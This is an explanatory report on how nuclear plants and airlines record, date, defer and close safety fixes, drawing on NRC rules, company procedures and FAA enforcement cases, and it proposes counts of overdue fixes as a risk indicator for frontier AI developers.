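# Corrective action backlogs in nuclear power and aviation as a model for tracking overdue safety fixes at AI developers

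## What a corrective action backlog is

A corrective action backlog is the set of safety problems that an organisation has recorded but not finished dealing with, whether or not the work is overdue. When somebody finds a defect at a nuclear power plant or an airline, staff record it, decide what to do about it and set a due date. The entry is an open item until they close it. Both industries call the safety fix a corrective action, and the system that holds the records is the corrective action programme.

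An invented but ordinary case shows how an item moves through such a system. On 3 March a worker at a nuclear plant sees water dripping from a valve stem and files a report. Her colleagues read it the next morning and agree that the leak is small and that the valve still opens and closes. They assign the maintenance department to replace the packing (the soft ring that seals the stem) and set a due date of 30 June. In the meantime, an operator will measure the drip once a week to check whether it is growing. The weekly check is an interim measure, which reduces the risk until the fix is done. Regulators call it a compensatory measure.

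On 10 June the planners realise that nobody can shut off the water to this valve while the reactor is running, so they move the job to the autumn refuelling shutdown. Their decision to do the fix later than planned is a deferral. A manager then changes the due date to 31 October, which is an extension. Other work overruns during the shutdown, and the plant restarts with the old packing still in the valve. On 1 November the item is overdue because its due date has passed and it is still open. Measured against the original due date, it has been overdue since 1 July.

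Deferral and extension usually go together, but either can happen without the other. Planners can take a job off the schedule without changing its due date in the tracking system, so the item is counted as overdue once that date passes. A clerk can also extend forty due dates in an afternoon without anyone having thought about the repairs. A plant that extends dates this way reports fewer overdue items than one that leaves them unchanged, but it is probably the worse run of the two.

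Eventually a mechanic replaces the packing and somebody closes the item, which means deciding that it needs no further tracking. Closing it doesn't prove that the leak has stopped for good, so for more serious problems plants add an effectiveness review, a later check that the fix removed the problem.

### Old items and late items

Age and lateness are easy to confuse, and a backlog report that mixes them up will send managers to the wrong items. Age runs from the day of the report. Lateness runs from a due date. Suppose that the same plant has just three open items on 1 September:

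| Open item | Reported | First due date | Current due date | Age on 1 September | Late against first date | Late against current date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded pipe support | 1 March of the previous year | 31 October | 31 October | 549 days | No | No |
| Leaking valve | 3 March | 30 June | 31 October | 182 days | 63 days | No |
| Dead battery in a fire alarm panel | 24 August | 27 August | 27 August | 8 days | 5 days | 5 days |

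The pipe support is by far the oldest item, but it is on time. Engineers calculated that it would hold until the October shutdown, when a crew can reach it, and made that the due date from the start. The battery item is about a week old and already late, so a manager with time for one question should probably ask about it. The valve is late or on time depending on which date is used. The backlog is therefore three items, of which one or two are overdue. Anyone calculating an overdue rate has to choose which date to use.

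An ageing item is one that has been open for a long time, whether or not it is past its due date. Its age shows how long the plant has had the problem, while an overdue item shows that the plant has missed a date it agreed to.

A due date set far enough ahead keeps an item off the overdue list for years without an extension, but the unfixed problem can still cause harm. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US federal agency for nuclear safety, watch for this. The procedure they have followed since 1 September, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), lists a plant's acceptance of degraded equipment over a long period as one warning sign. The evidence might be a decision to use a defective part as it is, a loosened engineering limit, or repeated work orders for the same fault. Deferred work preceded the damage that workers found at the Davis-Besse reactor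 in Ohio in 2002.

### Who sets the dates and who checks them

The company that runs a nuclear plant is called the licensee because it needs a licence from the NRC. It operates the corrective action programme, ranks the problems, sets most of the due dates and pays for the repairs. The NRC (2026) lists issuing licences, conducting inspections and enforcing regulations among its responsibilities. In the case of the leaking valve, an NRC inspector would not normally have chosen 30 June or approved the move to 31 October. The inspector would read the records afterwards and judge whether the licensee had handled the leak acceptably.

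Those records may be spread across more than one system. The NRC procedure covers every method a licensee uses to find, rank, evaluate and correct deficiencies, and names two common ones: the corrective action programme and the work management programme, which schedules maintenance. The report of the leak might be in the first and the job of replacing the packing in the second. If staff close the report once the job exists, the leak drops out of the corrective action backlog before the valve is fixed. A count of open items is therefore of little use unless readers know which systems it covers.

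In aviation, the airline has roughly the licensee's role. Its pilots and mechanics find defects, and its maintenance department repairs or defers them. The U.S. regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is more directly involved in setting deadlines. An airline may fly with certain equipment out of order only under an approved minimum equipment list, which sets conditions and a repair deadline for each item. For a defect that affects a whole aircraft type, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair within a stated time.

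An airline that keeps flying an aircraft past such a deadline has broken a rule that sets a specific limit, while a nuclear licensee that misses a date it set for itself may or may not have broken a rule, depending on one short paragraph of US regulation.

### Criterion XVI

The paragraph is Criterion XVI of Appendix B to Part 50, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Appendix B, which dates from 1970, contains eighteen quality assurance criteria for nuclear plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition, includes amendments up to March 2026.

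Criterion XVI requires a licensee to have measures to ensure that "conditions adverse to quality" are "promptly identified and corrected". These conditions include failures, malfunctions, deficiencies, deviations, defective equipment and nonconformances (things that don't match their specification). If a condition is significant, the licensee must also find its cause, act to prevent it from happening again, and document the condition, the cause and the action and report them to the appropriate levels of management.

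For the leaking valve, the general duty means stopping the leak. If the packing had instead failed in six valves and one of them had jammed during a shutdown, the licensee would very likely have to treat the condition as significant. To meet the heavier duty, the licensee would have to find out why the packing kept failing and deal with the other valves, as well as repacking the jammed one.

Criterion XVI doesn't set a deadline in days or define "promptly" or "significant", so licensees write their own procedures. DPC, the cooperative that owned the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin, listed a separate "Timeliness Guideline" among the references to its corrective action procedure. The NRC's inspection procedure calls for correction in a time "commensurate with" the safety significance of the problem. Under that standard, a slow drip might reasonably wait for the next refuelling shutdown,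 while a failed emergency generator would need repair sooner. Licensees can defer a fix, but inspectors look for evidence that they evaluated the risk of waiting, including what interim measures were needed.

At one US plant, a relief valve on a steam generator failed during an unplanned shutdown in January 2024. The licensee did not identify and correct the condition that caused the failure, and the same valve failed again during another unplanned shutdown in March. NRC inspectors recorded a violation of Criterion XVI and rated the finding Green, the lowest of the agency's four colour grades. As the inspectors described it, the violation was based on the uncorrected condition and the repeat failure, not on a missed due date.

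The second, more serious case involved the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 the NRC issued the plant's licensee a notice of violation for failing to promptly identify and correct a condition affecting an emergency diesel generator. The generator became inoperable as a result. Emergency diesel generators power safety equipment when a plant loses its normal electricity supply. The NRC rated the finding White, meaning low to moderate safety significance.

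An overdue count measures whether a plant meets its own dates, which is a narrower test than legal compliance. A licensee can breach Criterion XVI with no overdue items if it never understood a problem well enough to record the right fix. It can also miss an internal date by a week without a breach if the date was cautious and the problem minor.

Appendix B applies only to activities that affect the safety functions of equipment needed to prevent serious accidents or limit their consequences, so the criterion doesn't cover a broken lift in the office block. The text refers throughout to the "applicant", but under a footnote reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, the requirements still apply once the applicant has its licence.

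Criterion I of the appendix also bears on who should decide about delays. According to the eCFR text, the people who perform quality assurance must report at a level that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Deferrals very often involve this conflict. In the example, the planners wanted to avoid doing the job while the reactor was running, and the October crew wanted to restart on time. Criterion I requires that quality assurance staff have the authority and freedom to raise the problem and to verify that a solution has been implemented, but it does not require them to approve each new date.

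The NRC imposes the same corrective action duties, in nearly identical wording, on other parts of the nuclear industry. *§ 71.133 Corrective action* covers the packaging and transport of radioactive material, and *§ 72.172 Corrective action* covers the storage of spent fuel. In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for reactors, with quality assurance requirements graded by safety and risk significance. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Appendix B would remain for applicants that do not choose Appendix T, and the NRC's chairman was aiming for commission review of a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

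### The overdue count as a key risk indicator

Managers of dangerous technology find it hard to measure safety by counting catastrophes, because catastrophes hardly ever happen. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures as less than one per billion flight hours. At exactly that limit, an airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 300,000 hours in all, would expect one catastrophe in about 3,300 years. Even at a rate a hundred times worse, it would wait 33 years on average, so it learns almost nothing about its safety from another year without a crash.

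A key risk indicator is a measure that managers watch because a change in it may give early warning of rising risk. Campos and colleagues define these indicators as measurable proxies for risk and give each one a threshold that, when crossed, triggers a response agreed in advance. They pair them with key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the safeguards work.

A count of overdue safety fixes could go under either heading. Each overdue item is a hazard that remains, and a growing number of them is evidence that the repair system is not keeping up. The label probably matters less than having a threshold that requires action, because without one the count is only reported. A plant might decide, for instance, that having more than five overdue items on safety equipment requires the site director to move staff from other projects.

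Before a corrective action can become overdue, someone has noticed the hazard, colleagues have agreed that it needs fixing, and the organisation has set a date. Counting overdue items therefore doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of an accident or guess at undiscovered dangers. If the fix is still missing after that date, the organisation's own records show that it hasn't done what it judged necessary. That makes the count a reasonable candidate for a key risk indicator, but it doesn't establish that plants or airlines with more overdue items have more accidents, which would take data to show.

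The same question arises for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because they also learn of safety problems that they do not fix immediately. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that these companies' published safety policies generally did not draw on established risk management. A count of overdue safety fixes is one of the few established risk management tools that a company could adopt without agreement on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

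## How a nuclear plant turns a reported problem into a dated fix

A nuclear plant sets the due date for a fix fairly late in the process, after operators have judged whether the equipment still works and a committee has decided how much the problem matters. Procedures from two companies show the steps. One is from Xcel Energy, which runs the Monticello and Prairie Island plants in Minnesota. Chesnutt (2014), an Xcel licensing engineer, attached the 58-page procedure to an email to the NRC, *Follow-up Discussion Regarding Trends in ISFSI Dose Rates*. The other is Eskom's *The Corrective Action Process* (2020), which applies to the Koeberg plant in South Africa. The two procedures agree on most of the steps, though both companies may have changed their rules since.

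### Filing the report

Any employee or contractor at Koeberg can file a condition report, and Eskom wants it within 48 hours of the discovery. Xcel's limit is 24 hours, and it applies even to a problem the finder has already fixed, because the plant also uses the reports to look for patterns. Staff who are unsure whether something deserves a report must file one. They describe what they found, what standard it falls short of and what harm it has done or could do, but may not name individuals.

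The form alone is too slow for problems that might affect safety, so Xcel's staff must also immediately tell the shift manager, who is in charge of the operators on duty.

This step can fail because nobody reports the problem or because the report is vague, since everyone afterwards works from it. Koeberg's shift manager has to grade a report on its written contents alone, and "valve leaking" could describe a drip or a jet.

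### Deciding whether the equipment still works

Operators see an equipment report before the ranking committee does. At Xcel, a senior reactor operator, who is licensed to direct the running of the reactor, reads the report and decides whether the equipment can still perform its safety function. This decision, called the operability determination, applies to equipment in the plant's technical specifications, the part of the operating licence that lists what has to work and when. The only possible results are operable and inoperable.

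A pump can be worn, leaking or out of specification and still be operable. Xcel classes such equipment as "operable but degraded" or "operable but non-conforming". For the leaking valve, the operator would ask whether it will still open and close when needed. Koeberg's shift manager must also consider whether the same fault could disable other equipment. If it isn't clear whether equipment is operable, Xcel's operator makes an immediate decision and asks for a fuller assessment. If that assessment doesn't support the decision, the person doing it must tell the shift manager at once.

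The main risk is that an operator wrongly declares a pump operable, leaving the plant to rely on a pump that may not start. Operators face some pressure to call it operable, because declaring it inoperable can set a deadline for action.

#### The clock in the licence

For each system they cover, the technical specifications set the minimum equipment that must be working, known as a limiting condition for operation. When the plant falls below that minimum, its operators have a fixed time to restore the equipment. If they can't, they must move the reactor to a safer operating state, which usually means shutting it down. A common version for a plant with two emergency diesel generators allows 72 hours to repair one. If the generator is still inoperable after that, the operators have 6 hours to shut the reactor down and 36 hours to cool it.

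The time limit lets the plant run for a while with less protection than its designers intended, on the reasoning that a second failure within three days is unlikely. It is much stricter than a due date in a tracking system, because it is part of the licence and a plant manager can't extend it without the NRC's agreement. Xcel puts failure to carry out one of these required actions in its highest severity class.

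For work that must come before a restart, Xcel's operators can also attach a "mode change restraint" to a job, which bars the reactor from entering a given operating state until the job is done. Only a senior reactor operator can approve its removal. Xcel reserves restraints for requirements that the technical specifications tie to an operating state. A restraint would have stopped the plant in the valve example from restarting with the old packing, but a slow drip from an operable valve probably wouldn't get one.

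#### Interim measures

Most degraded equipment is still operable, so the plant's licence sets no deadline for repairing it, and the wait can last months. Interim measures make this wait tolerable, and they are meant to come before the permanent repair. On Xcel's priority scale of 1 to 100, an interim action scores 99, 90 or 85, depending on the severity of the problem, while the corresponding permanent repair scores 85, 78 or 64.

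If an operability determination leads to a compensatory measure, Xcel's engineers have 7 days to work out whether the equipment had already been inoperable without anyone knowing. Its licensing staff have 14 days to decide whether the company should have reported this.

An interim measure can fail without anyone noticing. The weekly check on the dripping valve reduces the risk only if somebody does it and knows what leakage rate requires action. The check can also make the repair look less urgent, because each week without trouble seems to confirm that the plant can tolerate the leak.

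### Ranking the problem

Next, a screening team ranks the report. Xcel's site teams meet at least three times a week, with members from operations, maintenance, engineering and two other departments. The company's internal oversight group doesn't count towards the quorum, because it is supposed to stay independent.

The team rates how bad the actual or potential consequences are, and how likely the problem is to recur if nobody acts. Together the two ratings give a severity level:

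- Level A covers the gravest problems, such as an unplanned loss of the cooling that a reactor needs even after shutdown.
- Level B includes failures of safety-related equipment.
- Level C includes drawing errors that affect operations.
- Level D covers matters such as arriving late for training.

Ranking a problem too low is the most damaging mistake in the process, because the level determines how deeply anyone investigates, how soon the fix is due and how senior a manager has to approve a delay. Xcel's matrix is particularly weak at catching small recurring faults. A problem with low consequences is level C even if it is certain to recur, so somebody has to notice the pattern separately. Xcel does tell its screeners to flag abnormal conditions that nobody can readily explain, and gives the example of rust on the containment air filters at Davis-Besse.

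Eskom deals with underrating by making staff compare each problem with the most severe categories first. Its procedure also covers the leaking valve. It counts a gland (the part that holds the packing) as a component failure if it needs repacking, but not if it only needs tightening. Component engineers at Koeberg would therefore log the drip and look for similar failures elsewhere.

### Finding the cause

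How far staff look for a cause depends on the problem's ranking. Koeberg distinguishes three depths. The direct cause is the immediate one, such as a valve leak that put water on the floor. Correcting an apparent cause should make a repeat less likely, and correcting a root cause should prevent it. If the problem is the leaking valve itself, the direct cause might be worn packing. Investigators who looked further might find that mechanics had fitted packing that can't withstand the temperature, and then that the parts catalogue lists the wrong grade for that valve. A plant that stopped at the direct cause would install new packing of the same grade.

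A plant can't run a full root cause investigation for every small leak, so Xcel's screening team considers both how severe a problem is and whether staff already know its cause and remedy. A level C problem with a known cause and remedy goes straight to repair. A level A problem gets a root cause evaluation by default, normally within 30 days.

This is a sensible way to ration investigators, but the team rates the uncertainty before anyone has investigated. A team that is confident but wrong will assign a smaller investigation than the problem needs. Both companies' rules for repeat events partly remedy this. If a similar event led to an evaluation in the previous three years, Koeberg's investigators have to consider whether the earlier investigation was deficient or its fixes ineffective. For a repeat event, Xcel requires one report on the event and another on how the earlier fix failed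 to prevent it.

### Setting the date and moving it

Each fix then gets an owner and a due date. Eskom requires the group that will do the work to agree to both the action and the date, with a signature or an email as proof. At Xcel the type of work and the severity level determine the date, and also who can move it. These are the main entries in the tables that Chesnutt sent:

| Type of work | First due date | Who approves the first extension | Who approves later ones |
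|---|---|---|---|
| Action to stop a significant problem from recurring | As soon as practical | Review board | Review board |
| Repair of equipment that is operable but degraded | As soon as practical, and no later than the next refuelling shutdown | Engineering director | Engineering director |
| Interim action, level A or B | Generally within 30 days | Senior manager | Site vice president |
| Ordinary corrective action, level A or B | Within 60 days | Manager | Senior manager |
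| Ordinary corrective action, level C | Within 90 days | Supervisor | General supervisor or higher |
| General administrative action | Within 180 days | Nobody | Nobody |

For a level C item, the person who wants more time must record why the date can't be met, what risk the delay brings and who has the authority to approve it. Level A and B items need a separate form. Koeberg's process is simpler. The group manager approves a first extension, the department manager a second and the power station manager a third. Both companies allow repeated delays but make each one more awkward to ask for, which probably works as long as senior managers don't routinely approve every request.

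Xcel's definition of an extension has a small gap because it excludes date changes the owner makes before accepting the assignment. The "first" due date in the records may therefore be the second one proposed.

Some late work also stays out of the figures. With a senior manager's approval, Xcel can mark an item as a "management exception" if it depends on a plant shutdown, on parts with long delivery times or on a long project with its own milestones. The item keeps a due date but drops out of the company's backlog and timeliness indicators. Level D items don't count towards the size or average age of the backlog either. Koeberg uses the same term for investigations that must wait for a shutdown or for the equipment's manufacturer. These exceptions are reasonable, as the leaking valve shows, but they leave out of the count some of the items likely to wait longest.

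### Handing over the work and closing the item

Most physical repairs pass to the maintenance schedule as work orders, and design changes go to engineering. At Xcel, a level C report can close as soon as staff have linked it to a work order, so a level C report on the leaking valve could leave the backlog in March. A level A or B report needs its own tracking item, which stays open until the job and any follow-up test are finished or somebody cancels the work order. After a cancellation, the person responsible for the report should find another solution or justify leaving the problem alone.

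The same drip would have been handled differently if operators had classed the valve as operable but degraded, which is one of Xcel's examples of level B. The repair would have been due by the end of the autumn shutdown. To restart without it, the plant would have needed the engineering director's approval and a written explanation of why the work could not be done before restart.

Work orders can be cancelled, so Xcel's screening team checks the results of work request screening to make sure that no report is closed in favour of a request that is about to be dropped. But a planner who cancels the job six months later to make room for other work may not realise that it was the only remaining record of a safety problem. NRC inspectors expect a cancelled job to get the same evaluation as a deferred one.

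A supervisor reviews the evidence before an item that stays in the programme is closed. Xcel's test is whether a competent person could judge from the request and the record of the work that the owner had done what was asked. If the fix proves inadequate, the supervisor reopens the item and files a new report about the poor closure. A supervisor can also accept that work was not done if there is a written reason, such as that the problem no longer exists. This option isn't available for actions meant to stop a significant problem from recurring.

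Koeberg's station committee periodically reviews all open corrective actions and supports closing those whose value nobody can substantiate. Any long-running list needs some items removed, but a committee under pressure to reduce its backlog could use the same review to close actions without fixing anything.

The last step for major fixes is an effectiveness review, which Xcel requires for every significant condition adverse to quality. Even for a level A problem, the review scores 48 on the priority scale, compared with 90 for the action it checks, and a supervisor can approve the review's first extension. A review can also come too early to be useful. If packing normally lasts two years, a review after two months will show little about whether the new grade is better.

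### The case for putting less into the programme

The system creates a lot of paperwork because it handles problems as different as lost reactor cooling and lateness for training. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, has campaigned to reduce that paperwork. In *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, NEI offers greater efficiency through fewer administrative requirements. In a later bulletin, *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability*, it asks station leaders to adopt common practices and tools.

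The guidance document behind this effort is NEI 16-07, which NEI sent to the NRC as a draft in May 2017. It describes how plants could handle some conditions adverse to quality through other approved processes, or enter them directly into those processes without using the corrective action programme. According to Uesaka's *Improvement of the Corrective Action Program in the decommissioning plant*, the guidance grades a condition partly by whether there was a performance deficiency. NEI told the NRC that the guidance would also make the workforce better at finding and addressing problems. That is plausible, because a screening team with eighty reports to read in a morning will give the important ones less thought than a team with twenty.

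NEI did not ask for the regulator's approval, but the staff sent comments anyway. NRC's *Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017) warns that spreading these conditions over several processes could make it harder for licensees and inspectors to spot adverse trends and the cumulative effect of corrective action backlogs. Suppose six valves in six systems develop slow drips because of one bad batch of packing. An analyst might connect them if they are all in a single database with a shared code for packing leaks. If they are six work orders assigned to different planners, each planner sees a trivial job and has no reason to look at the other five.

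The letter also notes that moving a condition to another process doesn't remove any legal duty, since that process must then meet the same quality assurance requirements. The draft reserved root cause analysis for significant conditions that combined high risk with an unclear or complex cause, and the NRC staff warned that an inadequate analysis could leave the real cause uncorrected. Where a significant condition couldn't practically be eliminated, the draft accepted a fix that limited the consequences of a repeat. In response, the staff quoted Criterion XVI, which requires action to preclude repetition.

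The NRC neither endorsed nor rejected NEI 16-07, and its current inspection procedure lists the guidance among the unendorsed industry documents that licensees may commit to follow. The main question is whether plants gain more from saving staff attention or from keeping minor reports together so that patterns are visible. NEI's argument is strongest for matters such as training attendance, which have little to do with whether a pump will start. It is weaker for minor equipment faults, which are significant only when there are many of them. Xcel's procedure suggests a compromise in which staff record everything in one place and give it a trend code, but level D items need no extension approvals and don't count in the backlog. That saves much of the administration and keeps the evidence together, although somebody still has to read and code every entry.

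### Starting again at a research reactor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a research reactor at its Center for Neutron Research (NCNR) in Maryland. On 3 February 2021 a fuel element overheated and was damaged. In a later presentation for other research reactor operators, NCNR described its corrective action programme at the time as ineffective and poorly implemented. Staff saw it as a paperwork exercise at best, and at worst as a way for management to punish them. A programme with that reputation may well have a short backlog, because people who expect punishment don't file reports.

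A confirmatory order required the centre to rebuild the programme and to maintain it as part of its licence. The centre lacked the resources for a system as large as a power plant's, so its managers designed a smaller one. It uses fixed triggers to sort problems into levels, with as little decision-making and personal judgement as possible. For every problem, staff then record the facts, evaluate them, fix the problem, check the fix and document it. Only the more serious levels require a deep investigation. The managers wanted a very low threshold for reporting, and where possible they separated finding a problem from fixing it, because otherwise the person who reports a problem may also have to fix it.

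NCNR was using four levels by March 2023, about two years after the accident. Outside consultants were reviewing the process at the time, and NCNR didn't expect to finish its formal methods for finding causes until late 2023 or early 2024. It gives no budget or staff numbers for the work, but its plans included initial and recurring training and comparisons with other facilities.

NCNR's own list of difficulties gives reason to doubt the presentation's claim that a corrective action programme generally fixes itself if management gives it enough importance. After what NCNR calls generations of "loose and fast operation", staff still felt that paperwork wasn't real work. The first wave of reports threatened to overwhelm the new system, which lends some support to NEI's complaint about volume, at least for a small organisation that has just lowered its reporting threshold. Management attention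 could help with both problems, but it could not by itself supply people who knew how to analyse a cause, describe a problem so that someone could act on it, or set firm criteria for closing an item. NCNR named the shortage of these skills and resources as a significant source of delay.

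## How airlines and aviation regulators limit deferred repairs

Under *Inoperative instruments and equipment* in the eCFR, an airliner by default may not take off with broken equipment unless the FAA has agreed in advance that the aircraft can fly safely without it. This leaves airlines much less freedom than nuclear plants, which choose most of the due dates for their own repairs. To defer a repair, a mechanic must find the item on the airline's minimum equipment list, meet the conditions listed for it and finish the repair within the stated time. If the item isn't on the list, the aircraft stays grounded until the item is fixed.

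A panel of FAA specialists draws up a master list of the equipment each type of aircraft can fly without, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline writes its own list from the master and can make it stricter but not looser. The reasoning is that no single flight needs everything on board. An aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions can do without de-icing equipment, and one that won't fly at night may not need a landing light. The lists leave out wings, engines and landing gear, which every flight needs.

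### Repair categories and conditions

The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a guidance circular that isn't itself binding, describes four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Extension the airline can give itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list states for that item, in days, flights or hours | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
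| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

These are consecutive calendar days, and the day of discovery doesn't count. If a pilot records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. For a category C fault it has until the end of 5 February.

An airline that extends a category B or C deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the agency can deny the airline this privilege if it sees abuse. The FAA must approve any second extension, and even a first one in categories A and D. An airline manager who wants to keep an aircraft in service therefore can't repeatedly postpone a repair without the regulator's approval, whereas at the Xcel nuclear plants, repeated extensions go to more senior managers of the same company.

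The conditions beside each item are interim measures. Some require work by a mechanic before the aircraft flies, such as locking a faulty valve shut. Others restrict the flight. For example, an aircraft with faulty distance-measuring equipment might have to stay below 24,000 feet. The FAA won't approve a list in which an airline writes only that an item may be inoperative "unless required" by regulation, because the crew would then have to work out what the regulations require.

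Airlines and the FAA settle these measures before anything breaks, so they don't have to devise them with a full aircraft waiting at the gate. This is probably the system's greatest strength. A nuclear plant's staff often have to devise an interim measure after they find the fault, under pressure to keep the plant running.

The list's weakness is that it mostly treats each item separately. The FAA tells airline staff to consider how several broken items might interact, and what would happen if something else failed in flight. But there is no limit on how many repairs an airline can defer at once. A supervisor at the airline is supposed to watch the total by reviewing the number of deferred items on each aircraft, the reason for each delay and the expected repair date. The airline also needs a plan to have the parts, people and hangar space ready in time.

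### What happens when the time runs out

Once a repair deadline passes, the aircraft is no longer legally airworthy and the airline must ground it, without anyone having to argue that the repair matters. The airline loses money every day the aircraft sits idle, so the cost of delay falls on the organisation that can end it. The time limits in a reactor's technical specifications work in much the same way. An ordinary due date doesn't stop operations. When the leaking valve passed its due date of 31 October, the plant kept running with one more item on its overdue list.

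The FAA has also had trouble with ordinary due dates. In December 2007 American Airlines told the agency that a mechanic whose authorisation had expired had inspected the repairs to a fire-damaged aircraft. The FAA asked for a comprehensive corrective action plan within 20 days, then granted an extension. In September 2008 American submitted the plan, which proposed counselling and retraining the mechanic. A joint FAA and airline team had already made 35 recommendations about this kind of inspection in May 2006, and American expected to carry out the last of them in April 2010. No aircraft had to stop flying while the plan and the recommended changes were late.

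*FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010) describes the case. It is an audit report from the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the FAA.

### Airworthiness directives

According to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive applies even to aircraft on which nobody has noticed a problem. An operator that hasn't complied commits a new violation each time it flies the aircraft.

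An airline that can't meet a directive's deadline may propose a later date or another way of dealing with the hazard, but it must show that its proposal gives an acceptable level of safety. The inspector who normally oversees the airline can comment, but the manager of the FAA office named in the directive decides. Without that approval, the airline's usual option is to fly the aircraft to a repair facility, and the FAA can refuse permission for that flight if it thinks the aircraft can't be moved safely.

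Directives are easier to miss than broken equipment, because a pilot will probably notice a dead instrument, but an aircraft with an uninspected fuselage looks and flies like any other. A 2004 directive required airlines to check older Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. Southwest Airlines missed the checks on 46 aircraft. According to a statement by the DOT Office of Inspector General, these aircraft made over 60,000 flights in breach of the directive over as much as nine months, carrying an estimated 6 million passengers. That is an average of about 1,300 flights per aircraft, or more than a quarter of the 4,500-flight inspection interval.

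Southwest said it discovered the violation on 14 March 2007, and it told an FAA inspector the next day. Until then, the airline's own count of overdue inspections would presumably have left out all 46 aircraft. FAA inspectors were supposed to make sure that airlines grounded aircraft in breach of a directive, but the DOT Office of Inspector General later reported that this inspector did not tell Southwest to ground them. The inspector instead encouraged the airline to file a formal voluntary disclosure. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights over the next nine days.

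In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, which would have been the largest penalty ever against an airline. *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that the airline said it would appeal, and that it called the inspections "routine and redundant" and the matter "never a safety of flight issue". Southwest may have been right about the danger, since an inspection interval of this kind normally includes some margin. But only the FAA can decide to use that margin, and for most of the nine months Southwest apparently didn't know it had exceeded the interval.

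In 2007 an FAA inspector let Southwest fly for nine days with uninspected fuselages. The FAA later checked how other airlines were complying with directives. In April 2008 American Airlines grounded its MD-80s, its largest fleet, because wiring in their wheel wells didn't meet the terms of a directive, and it cancelled more than 3,000 flights within a week. Southwest's aircraft had kept flying under the same law, although they were arguably the greater hazard. Even a deadline with an automatic legal consequence therefore depends on somebody noticing the breach and stopping the aircraft.

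### What the FAA did with a rising count

An aircraft with an expired deferral can't legally fly, so an airline's count of overdue repairs should stay close to zero even if its maintenance is going badly. The number of deferrals still within their deadlines is a better measure of how well maintenance is going. In February 2008, someone complained to the inspector general that American Airlines was deferring too many repairs and abusing its minimum equipment list. The complainant made ten allegations and also sent them to the FAA.

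The DOT Office of Inspector General confirmed that deferrals had increased. American averaged 298 open deferrals a day in 2004 and 394 in the first five months of 2008, up 32%. The fleet shrank over that period, so deferrals per aircraft rose more, from 0.42 to 0.60, or about 43%.

FAA inspectors already had the daily count of deferrals, but they hadn't looked at which parts American was deferring or why. If the 96 extra deferrals were spread across dozens of systems, the airline might have been short of mechanics or spare parts. If sixty of them involved the same pump, the problem would be the pump, which would call for a quite different remedy. The auditors acknowledged that a rise in deferrals doesn't necessarily mean more risk, but they thought the pattern could reveal a fault across the fleet or an airline in financial trouble that was putting off work to save money.

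The FAA office responsible for American did not investigate the allegation of abuse, on the grounds that the complainant had supplied no supporting data. But American had itself reported at least 13 misuses of the list to the FAA since January 2007, including the deferral of a navigation component that wasn't on it. The FAA was also overdue to inspect the airline's deferral programme, which it was supposed to do every five years. Inspectors completed the inspection in May 2008, almost seven years after the previous one. In August the agency proposed a $4.1 million penalty for inappropriate use of the list, which American disputed.

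By November 2009 the average had fallen to 254 open deferrals a day, and the figure per aircraft was back to 0.42. The FAA told the auditors that its oversight had already identified most of the problems in their report. The auditors replied that the FAA had acted only after they briefed its officials. The FAA agreed to have inspectors track the types of items deferred and find the reasons for significant increases.

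More recently, BCG, a consultancy that works with airlines, reported that overdue deferrals had risen by 70% to 90% "in recent years" during critical periods. Deferrals in its one-day category rose by 60% to 75%, and those in its two-day category by 40% to 60%. These figures are hard to use because BCG doesn't name the airlines, give a starting year or define "overdue". If the word means past the legal limit, every such aircraft should be grounded, yet BCG says that the decline in maintenance performance does not affect operational safety. BCG may instead mean past targets that airlines set for themselves.

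When deferrals pile up, according to BCG, mechanics have to deal first with those that are about to ground an aircraft. They make time by putting off planned inspections and preventive work, and more equipment then fails, which adds to the backlog. Shortages of parts and experienced staff make this cycle harder to break. At the airlines BCG studied, the same number of technicians completed 10% to 15% less work than before the pandemic. A hard deadline can therefore shift delays to less urgent work without reducing the total amount of delayed work.

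### Faults that never grow old

Hard deadlines also give mechanics a reason to close an item quickly, whether or not they have found the cause. If the fault returns, somebody opens a new item, and its age starts at zero. An aircraft can therefore have the same defect for months without any old or overdue items in its records.

In September 2007 the left engine of an American Airlines MD-80 caught fire soon after take-off from St. Louis. The aircraft landed at the second attempt with substantial structural damage, and none of the 143 people on board were hurt. In the 13 days before the flight, mechanics had replaced the engine's starter valve six times because the engine wouldn't start normally, but none of the replacements worked. The airline had a monitoring system that was supposed to detect this kind of repetition, but its staff didn't recognise the pattern.

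The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates US air accidents, concluded that American could have prevented the fire if it had found these repeated discrepancies. The FAA disagreed that the monitoring system was at fault. The DOT Office of Inspector General rejected the FAA's view, noting that American had accepted the need for changes. American later improved its tracking of repeat maintenance items.

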